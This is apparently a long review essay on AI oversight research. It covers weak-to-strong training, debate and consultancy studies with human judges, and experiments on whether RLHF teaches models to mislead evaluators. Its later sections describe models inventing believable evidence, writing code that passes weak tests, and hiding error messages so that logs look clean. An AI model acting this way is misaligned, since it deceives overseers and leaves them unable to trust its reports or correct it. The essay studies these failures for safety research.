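The auxiliary confidence loss shows why this matters. Burns and colleagues point out in an appendix that the loss is equivalent to training on a single blended target,

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x).$$

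Suppose the weak label is 80% "yes", the student's own answer is a firm "no", and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The target is then $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 = 0.2$, so the student trains toward "20% yes". Its answer outweighs the weak label without the student having to persuade the supervisor. Refinement methods are similar. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes them as using the large model's latent abilities to improve the weak labels, in the hope of avoiding the damage that training directly on a weak model's outputs can do. In both cases the student affects the training data but not the small model's original labels.

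Work from 2026 still relies on labels of this kind. Uzunoğlu and colleagues extended their filtering method into a chain, in which each trained student teaches the next. A student can pass its mistakes to its successor, but it has no way to argue with its own teacher.

The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* is an exception, because the weak model reads the strong model's answer before criticizing it. A plausible but wrong answer could lead the weak model to write a misleading critique, and the paper reports that critiques help as long as they are not misleading. But the training does not reward the strong model for fooling the critic, so in this respect the method is much safer than the frozen judge described earlier, whose approval was the reward.

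The reward-modeling task has a less obvious weakness. Its answer key recorded which responses human raters preferred after reading them, and some of those responses may have come from fairly strong models. If a slick wrong answer won a rater over, the key listed it as the better one. The small supervisor and the ceiling model both learned from such preferences, and the researchers scored every model against them. A student that shared the raters' weakness for slick answers would have gained accuracy by this measure. So persuasion may have been present in the task, and the PGR could not have revealed it. The first premise still holds, but "accuracy" on this task means agreement with people who had already been open to persuasion.

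There was also a practical reason to leave persuasion out in 2023. Radhakrishnan notes that generalization research is most interesting when the gap between the models is large, while methods in which an AI helps the supervisor require a supervisor that can at least follow basic instructions. GPT-2 was far below that level, so an experiment with a supervisor of its ability could hardly have measured persuasion. By 2026, small models could read a critique and test a program themselves, as the judges did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. However, the gaps in ability in those experiments were much narrower than the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

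### Whether people will judge what the model wrote

The second premise is true of RLHF because the raters' job is to compare a model's responses. It also seems likely to hold for more capable systems. Jeon and colleagues expect that people may struggle to give useful feedback on a superhuman model's outputs because the outputs will be too complex to understand fully. An overseer who can't fully understand an output will want an explanation, most obviously from the model itself or another model like it.

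But some plans for human supervision involve no such reading. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the 2023 paper, Leike describes training a large model on questions people can answer, so that it extends the concept of truth to questions they cannot. The people in this plan could finish labeling a fixed list of questions before the student's training begins. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, describes the set-up similarly, as a simulation of human supervisors who give a superhuman model imperfect training data. People who label in this way are as well protected from the student's arguments as a small model is, so the second premise is false for them and the argument does not apply.

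How much oversight could work this way depends on the question. In the 2024 talk, Leike gave three examples of the yes-or-no judgments that developers need. People can judge whether a statement is true without any model having written about it. Judging which of two assistant responses is better requires reading the responses. Judging whether an agent harmed someone during a long task requires a record of what the agent did, which may well include the agent's own account.

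In these last two cases, developers could have people label old material, such as responses from an earlier model, which the new student could not have tailored to them. This protection ends when the student is put to use. Many of the plans in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* turn the strong student into a reward model and then train another model to score well with it. If the labelers overrated confident prose, the reward model may have learned to do the same, and the new model can discover this by trial and error without ever interacting with the labelers. Leike writes that the team had not yet studied how a reward model trained this way holds up when another model optimizes against it, and Burns and colleagues suggest the same test for future work.

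Radhakrishnan proposes a different way to reduce the danger, which is to train AI systems in hard fields where people can check the results well, and hope that good behavior carries over to fields where they cannot. Radhakrishnan's tentative example is to train models on designing secure cryptographic protocols, in the hope that they will also behave well when doing AI safety research. People would still read what the model wrote, so the second premise would hold, but if the model defended a broken protocol persuasively, they could still test the protocol by trying to break it.

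On balance, the second premise describes most human feedback as developers now collect it, but not the arrangement that a frozen labeler most closely imitates, in which people answer questions in advance. A published PGR is a reasonable guide to that arrangement. Using it to predict how RLHF would go is a problem, and the 2023 paper encourages this by presenting its experiments as a response to the limits of RLHF.

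### What would test the remaining premises

To test whether seeing the model's explanation causes more wrong verdicts, researchers would have the same kind of people judge the same answers with and without it, then check the verdicts against a reliable answer key. They would need to count false acceptances and false rejections separately, since a defense can increase one while reducing the other, as it did for the model judges on the abstract puzzles. Debate studies have run similar comparisons with people.

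A drop in overseers' accuracy would not by itself show that a model had persuaded them. Leike describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a model only to solve grade-school mathematics problems correctly, not to convince anyone. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became less accurate as the training went on, probably just because the solutions had become harder to follow. This would still hurt oversight, and a frozen labeler that never reads solutions would not capture it either. But clearer writing could fix this problem, while it might make a misleading argument more persuasive.

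Testing the premise about learning requires comparing two students trained on labels with the same overall accuracy. One student's wrong labels would be people's ordinary mistakes, and the other's would be mistakes people made after reading a persuasive case. If the students performed equally well, it would be enough to know how often persuasion succeeds. There is reason to doubt that they would, since Burns and colleagues found that label sets with identical error rates can produce very different students.

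The experimenters should also record how sure the labelers were. In one of the protocols that Radhakrishnan suggests, a rater asks the model to criticize both of its own responses, picks the better one and states a confidence, and the reward model then trains only on the confident choices. This is sensible if confident choices are more likely to be right, as they were for the small models in the 2023 experiments, whose labels were usually well calibrated. Even so, Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. With human raters, a good argument for a wrong answer would probably make a person both more likely to be wrong and more confident. The filter would then keep choices that the model had talked people into and discard those they honestly doubted.

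The last premise, that nothing makes up for the harm, is the hardest to establish because it rules out every possible benefit of contact. To test it, researchers would need to have one group of people label alone and another spend the same number of hours working with the model's explanations and critiques, then compare the resulting students. Some forms of contact may well help. In another OpenAI experiment that Leike reports, people looked for faulty programs without being able to run them, and those with a critic model's help did better on average, but the difference was within the noise. But a critic of weak-to-strong research needs only the weaker premise that contact does more harm than good in the kind of oversight at issue.

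### The reply that the methods are complementary

Defenders of the experiments can answer that nobody offered them as a model of the whole oversight process. Burns and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to scalable oversight, which helps people supervise more capable systems, for example by giving them AI critiques or letting two models debate. In those methods, the supervisor interacts with the strong model to produce better labels. Weak-to-strong researchers study what a student can learn from labels that are still flawed. On this view, keeping overseers from being fooled is a job for scalable oversight, and weak-to-strong researchers are right to use a frozen labeler because it holds label quality fixed while they study the student.

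This defends the 2023 paper well, but it is a weaker defense of using the paper's numbers as a forecast. It relies on researchers being able to study the two halves separately and then join them, which works only if a student's response to flawed labels doesn't depend on where the flaws came from. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* lists several ways to join them. In one, people judge debates between models, and a strong model then learns to extend their judgments to new debates. Those judges would have just heard two models argue, so some of their errors could come from being persuaded. Until someone measures PGR with labels like theirs, a PGR from frozen labels on commonsense questions is little evidence of what the result would be.

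Radhakrishnan concludes that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction, mix them, and compare any method that uses only one of them with baselines that use the other. The post proposes testing all these methods in the same two settings. In the milder setting, the models are not trying to defeat their overseers, and researchers withhold the true answers and measure how accurate each method can get. Persuasion matters as much in this setting as in the other, since it requires no intent to mislead. In the harsher setting, the oversight method has to work even when a red team supplies copies of the model that try to undermine it.

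Radhakrishnan thinks the harsher test is probably unfair to many weak-to-strong methods. A commenter under the post expects that no weak-to-strong technique could look good on it, though some forms of scalable oversight could. If that is right, letting overseers see a hostile model's work might be the safer choice, despite the risk of persuasion, because they would have at least some chance of catching it. Leike is also wary of relying on generalization alone, because it requires a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can evaluate, and a superhuman model could be expected to notice when people are taking that leap.

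Leike also suggests a use for weak-to-strong training in which the frozen labeler's isolation would be an advantage. Developers would train their best model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained on human labels by weak-to-strong methods. If the people who wrote those labels had never read the best model's arguments, disagreements between the two models could point to verdicts that the best model had persuaded its overseers to give. But if the labelers had read those arguments, both models might make the same mistakes, and the evaluation would miss them.

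## What wrong arguments did to human judges in debate studies

In every debate study with human judges described here, some judges chose the wrong answer after hearing someone argue for it. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from about one in eight to nearly half. These studies are the most direct evidence on whether arguments cause wrong verdicts, but few of them can separate the errors that arguments caused from the ones judges would have made anyway.

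### Confusing arguments in the 2020 experiments

At OpenAI in 2019, people debated physics puzzles in front of human judges, with one debater defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. In one puzzle, described in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong but that the debaters could answer reliably. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, in ten minutes at most. Early debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

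Dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid defeat. One debater, when asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand and asked a new question in return. Others broke the problem down in a misleading way, then filled in the details with individually true statements.

Vague wording also helped them. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but no increase occurs. The debater switched meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the opponent had very little space to explain the trick to the judge.

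The team changed the rules to stop this. Each round now narrowed the debate to one disputed claim, and a debater could question an earlier "copy" of the opponent, who did not know how the debate had gone since. An opponent who changed the meaning of their words would contradict the copy. With human debaters, the team could only approximate such a copy.

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a tactic that survived the new rules. The dishonest debater builds a long argument in which nearly every step is true, and neither debater knows where the false step is. In a simple hypothetical example, a debater claims that a certain huge number has no prime factors, picks a value $X$, and argues that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater can prove in another way that the number has factors, so at least one of these claims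 must be false. But the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which one.

The physics arguments spread the same difficulty over many steps. If one step in fifty is false, a judge who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Honest arguments could be just as long, and a single mistake could ruin them too, so the dishonest debater could always claim that they contained one. Whether the argument was honest or dishonest, the judge saw one debater who trusted it and another who insisted that it had a flaw somewhere but could not find it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a hard-to-find flaw for every physics question they had studied.

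A judge who accepts this kind of argument has been persuaded by its reasons. But a more careful judge would not do much better, because even the debater who knows the right answer cannot find the error.

These experiments show how a wrong argument can survive a debate, but not how often it leads judges to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. The team had planned to measure this by comparing judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any information and after a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. It dropped the plan partly because it could improve the rules faster by looking for failures directly.

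### Telling persuasion from other errors

Suppose 100 people hear a case for a wrong answer and 40 accept the answer. If 20 of the 100 would have accepted it without hearing the case, the case added 20 errors. If 50 would have, it prevented 10. The 40 acceptances alone don't show whether the case did harm, so the comparison proposed earlier needs a baseline group that judges without the arguments.

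Even then, the comparison gives only a net effect. If $E_1$ is the error rate with arguments and $E_0$ the rate without them, then

$$E_1 - E_0 = m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{right}},$$

where $m_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of judges whom the arguments move from the right answer to the wrong one, and $m_{\text{right}}$ is the share they move the other way. A difference of zero could mean that the arguments move nobody, or that they move equal numbers in each direction. Researchers can separate these possibilities by recording each judge's opinion before and after.

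What the baseline group sees also matters. Debaters usually quote evidence as well as argue about it. If the baseline group sees neither the quotations nor the arguments, any difference between the groups could come from the quotations alone. The cleanest design gives both groups the same evidence and only one group the arguments.

### Arguments compared with the same evidence alone

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used this design. Its questions were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Professional writers read each story and wrote a short argument for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with one to three quotations as evidence. They earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, so those defending wrong answers had a reason to be convincing.

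The 194 judges were online workers who had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations from both sides, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. The quotations helped, but the arguments had no clear effect.

Judges do not seem to have run out of time. The median judge finished in 57 seconds with the arguments and 54 seconds without them. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments, but their mistrust did not correlate with accuracy. Those who said they had read the arguments were about as accurate as those who said they had ignored them.

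The arguments in this study did not respond to each other, which leaves out much of the point of a debate. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues hired writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. They also used better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 after a trial, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment, with the story open. Judges could abstain. Under the first scoring scheme it paid to answer when they were at least 60% sure, and under the second only when they were at least 75% sure. These were the results after the rebuttals:

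| What judges saw | When answering paid off | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the first scheme, judges who read the arguments gave about three more wrong verdicts per hundred, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. Neither the extra errors nor the extra confidence in wrong answers appeared under the second scheme. This suggests that judges can resist weak arguments if they have a good reason to be cautious, but the differences are so small that the evidence is weak.

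Of these studies, the two by Parrish and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of arguments on people, and they found little or none. There are two reasons not to apply that result directly to AI oversight. First, judges could check the writers' claims against the story, while overseers of stronger models often cannot check what they are told. Second, judges always read both sides. Someone rating a single model's work usually reads only one, and neither study had a group that read only the case for the wrong answer.

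### One advisor and no opponent

Consultancy is closer to that position. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges could not open the story. They saw only what an advisor wrote and the passages the advisor chose to quote, which the software verified as genuine. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team. They completed 413 sessions, some with human advisors and others with GPT-4.

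Judges were right in 74% of the human consultancies. When the consultant defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If there were equal numbers of sessions with honest and dishonest consultants, judges were right in about 88% of the honest ones.

Judges chose the wrong answer 40% of the time after questioning a dishonest consultant, which is less often than they would have alone. Before the arguments began, judges recorded a probability for each answer, and in 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%. They were essentially guessing, as the researchers intended, so the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses 50% as the baseline for both debate and consultancy.

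Still, these consultants did persuade some judges. A judge who starts at 50% and ends up confident in the wrong answer was swayed by what the consultant wrote. More judges moved toward the truth, helped by the quotations and by knowing that the consultant might be lying. Guessing is also a low bar for comparison. If overseers working alone would get a task wrong 20% of the time, a dishonest advisor who raised that to 40% would double their errors.

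Judges' confidence gives a less favorable picture than their accuracy. The researchers measured how much information a judge gained as

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{initial}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to the right answer. A judge who starts at 50%, is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence gains about 0.17 bits per session on average. Judges in the human consultancies gained about 0.01 bits per round, in sessions that averaged four rounds. Much of what they learned from honest consultants was canceled out by confident mistakes, which this measure penalizes heavily. In human debates the gain was 0.09 bits per round.

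GPT-4 was much less effective at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could often catch GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, or get it to make good points for the other side, and then knew which answer to pick. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, judges had no such clue and continued to doubt it. Michael and colleagues also note that GPT-4's training to be honest and helpful may have made it bad at lying.

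*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did not find this weakness in a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which it tested on questions from the same collection of stories. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The 21 human judges did considerably worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one. This gap was smaller in a separate test with two weaker models. So in this set-up, one-sided advice was more dangerous when the advisor was more skilled.

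Judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of Khan and colleagues' consultancies. Khan and colleagues, unlike Michael and colleagues, also tested people who saw the question and the two possible answers but no transcript. These people chose the wrong answer 40% of the time, but they judged 24 questions from a separate batch, which may have been easier or harder than the 47 in the main test.

The 22% error rate covers all sessions, whether the consultant defended the right answer or the wrong one. Assuming equal numbers of each, judges would have erred in about 44% of the sessions where the consultant defended the wrong answer even if every mistake had come from those sessions. That is close to the 40% error rate for people who saw no transcript. The study therefore offers no clear sign that consultants who defended wrong answers led to more wrong verdicts than seeing no transcript would have.

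### Missing evidence as a form of persuasion

Both teams read the transcripts behind the wrong verdicts and labeled the causes, allowing more than one per verdict. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from the consultant. This applied to 52% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74% in Khan and colleagues' study. Michael and colleagues attributed only 8% of the errors, two of about 25, to rhetoric and style. Khan and colleagues found that in 14% of the errors, the judge had sided with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

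Persuasion played more than a small part in the judges' errors, since someone who simply lacks information should stay near 50%. Judges who settled on the wrong answer did so because the consultant had made a case for it, often with real quotations that seemed to support it. This is the selective but true defense described earlier.

Many judges knew the consultant might be misleading them and asked for contrary evidence. When none came, they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Asking more questions did not solve this, and in Khan and colleagues' study, judges who could question debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

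The same uncertainty would affect someone overseeing an AI model that has access to far more material than the person could read, but it never affects a frozen labeler.

### Errors when an opponent could reply

Adding an opponent reduced errors in both studies. Judges were right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates, a 10-point improvement on consultancy with a $p$-value of 0.04. (They could not have reached 100%, because some of the questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. The researchers put the ceiling at about 92.5%.) In Khan and colleagues' study, judges were wrong in 12% of debates. The researchers attributed these errors to the following causes, among others:

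| Contributing cause | Michael and colleagues, human debates | Khan and colleagues, AI debates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent adequately | 21% | 26% |
| A false intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% |
| Rhetoric or style persuaded the judge | 8% | Not a category |

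In another quarter of Michael and colleagues' cases, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. Researchers could prevent this by requiring a second round.

Both teams found the honest debaters' errors encouraging, because AI systems should get better at finding the right quotation. That improvement might prevent the errors, but it doesn't explain why the judge believed the other side, which argued its case better in these debates. A wrong argument that wins because the right one was weak has still changed the verdict. An overseer reading the work of a model that is sometimes wrong will often see wrong arguments without a good reply.

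Judges' accuracy, as well as the researchers' reading of transcripts, provides evidence that better debaters help. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with weaker models on both sides of the debate, human judges became less accurate. In this setting, making a lone consultant more skilled did not improve judges' accuracy.

Judges' confidence also predicted their accuracy better in debates. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. But in Michael and colleagues' human debates, 12% of the verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were wrong, so filtering labels by confidence would still let some errors through.

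In Khan and colleagues' debates, pooling the verdicts of several judges raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling would not have helped this much if the wrong arguments had persuaded nearly every judge. But part of the gain might have come from some transcripts being better than others, and not only from judges noticing different things.

It is less certain how much of this success was due to the arguments. People in the no-transcript condition saw neither arguments nor quotations, so the difference between 60% and 88% reflects both. Of the judges surveyed, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations. In a related test, GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately when it read only the quotations than when it also read the arguments. This agrees with what Parrish and colleagues found with people.

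Short stories also suit debate well because a single certified quotation can often prove a claim false. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. There was no passage to quote in the long physics arguments that defeated Barnes and Christiano. The judges in these studies didn't start with strong opinions, so the results don't show how a debate affects someone who already believes the wrong answer.

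### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the facts

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested rhetoric directly by having AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original story had often blamed that person. Each side spoke three times, to set the scene, make its accusation and rebut the other. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones.

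The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal with one of four techniques:

- Anchoring, which has the debater return to information from early in the debate so that it frames what follows.
- Fallacies, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
- Jargon, meaning technical or legal language that adds no substance.
- Verbosity, meaning longer speeches.

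They applied each technique to each side of each story in two versions, which gave 64 rewritten debates, or 68 with the four originals. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without having read the story, picked the guilty suspect, and earned a small bonus if they were right.

The baseline here was the original debate, so it isolates something different from the baselines in earlier work:

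| Study | What judges had in the comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Planned baselines, later dropped | Nothing |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Story and quotations | Arguments from both sides |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Story and quotations | Arguments and rebuttals from both sides |
| Michael and colleagues | Only the question, with opening estimates near 50% | Arguments and quotations together |
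| Khan and colleagues | Only the question, from a separate batch | Arguments and quotations together |
| Liu and colleagues | The same debate without the added technique | The technique |

The study therefore cannot show whether hearing a debate is better or worse than hearing nothing. But it is the only one of these studies that can show that a particular way of arguing changed verdicts.

The statistical model gives the probability that a participant sides with the first speaker:

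$$P(\text{first speaker}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta X).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the RLHF formula. $X$ is $+1$ if the first speaker used a technique, $-1$ if the second speaker did and $0$ if neither did. A positive $\beta$ means that the techniques worked. The researchers converted it into percentage points with

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\alpha+\beta) - \sigma(\alpha-\beta)\big].$$

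Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that speaker used a technique, and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The model's estimate was a shift of 8.6 points toward the side with the technique, about half of that 17-point gap, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 and a $p$-value of 0.002.

All four techniques had positive estimates, but none was statistically significant on its own:

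| Technique | Shift toward the side that used it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

The data don't support ranking them either, since the differences between them are much smaller than the uncertainty. The largest estimate, for longer speeches, is the hardest to interpret because those speeches added a supporting reason as well as words. Some participants may have responded to the reason, which would be persuasion and not manipulation.

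The shift averages cases where the technique helped the correct side with cases where it helped the wrong side. It shows that participants responded to something other than the facts of the case, but not that the techniques made them less accurate overall. The main danger for training is that a model could win more often by learning these techniques, whichever answer it was defending.

The study's design probably made the techniques look stronger than they would in an ordinary debate. The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models before using it, and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the side with the technique and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model. Training against a judge selects text in a similar way, but the figure is still a poor guide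 to how people react to rhetoric in general.

The other feature is that the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original accusation and could not point out a new fallacy or object to the jargon, even though debate is supposed to work because an opponent can do so.

The study also used only four stories, and its main statistical model doesn't account for differences between them, so the interval understates the uncertainty about how far the result would extend to other cases.

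Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so their overall accuracy was close to chance. They seem to have favored the first speaker, but each story kept the same speaking order, so the first speaker may have had the stronger case in some stories. No group judged the suspects without a debate, so there is no way to know whether the arguments confused people or the puzzles were too hard to solve from six short speeches.

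After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias. Only 88 correctly named the side that had used a technique. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the rhetoric may have helped them discount it, but some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

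## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead

Researchers requested most of the misleading arguments in the debate studies. RLHF involves no such request, so overseers will see misleading text mainly if training teaches models to produce it. Training can do this in theory and in simulations, and a 2025 update to ChatGPT went wrong in a similar way with real users. It is still unclear how strongly ordinary training on raters' approval has this effect, because the best-known experiment to measure it on people had serious flaws.

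### How approval can reward misleading text

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well. Suppose a model answers a question wrong every time, and a rater approves only the wrong answer that happens to include an invented statistic. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to invent statistics, even if it had no intention to deceive.

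The size of the incentive depends on how often the model is right. If $a$ is the share of its answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that raters approve, and $e$ the share of wrong answers that they approve (the rate of false acceptance), then the overall approval rate is

$$A = a\,t + (1-a)\,e.$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right ($a = 0.5$), and raters approve 80% of the right ones ($t = 0.8$) and 40% of the wrong ones ($e = 0.4$), or 60% overall. Raising accuracy by 10 points would add 4 points of approval, while raising false acceptance, the share of wrong answers approved, by 10 points would add 5. In general, each point of accuracy adds $t-e$ points of approval, and each point of false acceptance adds $1-a$. Misleading text therefore raises approval most on tasks the model usually gets wrong, and accuracy raises it less when raters are easier to fool. If the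 model cannot become more accurate, it can gain approval only by making its answers more convincing.

Labels fixed in advance remove this incentive. The student may copy its labeler's mistakes, but it cannot influence the labeler into making new ones. In RLHF, the model writes the response $y$ and training raises its score $r(x,y)$, so training can change any feature of the text that affects the score.

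### When overseers see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models the problem mathematically for overseers who cannot see everything an AI system did. The overseer is otherwise ideal. They know what they want, can judge any outcome they fully observe, and supply unlimited comparisons, but they have to rate the system on what they believe happened.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages so that the log looks clean. To simplify, let a success be worth 1 and a failure 0, and suppose an overseer who sees a clean log assigns probability $p$ to a hidden error. A clean log gets a reward of $1-p$, whether or not the agent hid anything, while a visible error gets 0. Hiding errors therefore increases the agent's reward unless the overseer is certain that every clean log conceals one. More suspicion reduces the reward for a hidden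 error and for a real success by the same amount.

The general result compares a system's true value, $J$, with the value that the overseer believes it has, $J_{\text{obs}}$:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}.$$

Here $E^{+}$ is the average amount by which the overseer overestimates the system's work, and $E^{-}$ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. RLHF maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Unless one system maximizes both $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$, the resulting system has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best system. This makes the left side of the equation larger, so the overseer must overestimate the resulting system more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

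The paper calls the first outcome deceptive inflation. The second outcome can be wasteful if the system gives up useful work to make its good work visible, like a child who vacuums only the rooms their parents are in. When answers are either right or wrong and the overseer is always sure of the verdict, $E^{+}$ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, or $(1-a)\,e$ in the approval formula.

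The theorem describes the end point of perfect training, not how far or how fast real training moves toward it. It also concerns a problem caused by the overseer's lack of information, which more time or expertise would not fix. Most raters, however, can see the whole answer but have too little time to check it.

### The 2024 experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people in that position. They trained two models with about seven billion parameters each, small even by the standards of the time. One answered questions about stories from the same collection that the debate studies had used. It chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

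Automatic graders stood in for people during training. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on verdicts by Khan and colleagues' judges on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming grader ran only the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate people in a pilot study who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The grader's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another.

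Human evaluators then judged work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and grader used in training | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All wrong verdicts before | All wrong verdicts after |
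|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader trained on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, grader trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in false acceptance as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong answer on both tasks. The models' accuracy hardly changed, while approval rose by 6 to 14 points.

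Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The comparison is unusually clean for the reading task because each question had only two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times and changed only its argument. After the model was trained with the first grader, evaluators did worse than chance overall.

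The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for one side, which made its wrong answers harder to catch. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. One evaluator wrote four tests for a program, saw it pass them all and was certain that it was correct, but the program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

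The researchers also trained models with the true answers as the reward. These models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect graders caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that neither grader for the reading task saw the story during training. The graders saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so they could not tell whether a quotation was real.

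The model also had too little information, because the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens (word fragments), less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. When the researchers repeated the original training, the models settled on one letter, "A" or "B", and gave it about 98% of the time.

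In terms of the approval formula, the model could seldom raise its accuracy, and the grader could not have rewarded it for doing so, which left it little to learn except how to argue convincingly. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

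They then repaired one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general grader. They gave both the model and the grader the full story, switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the grader's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

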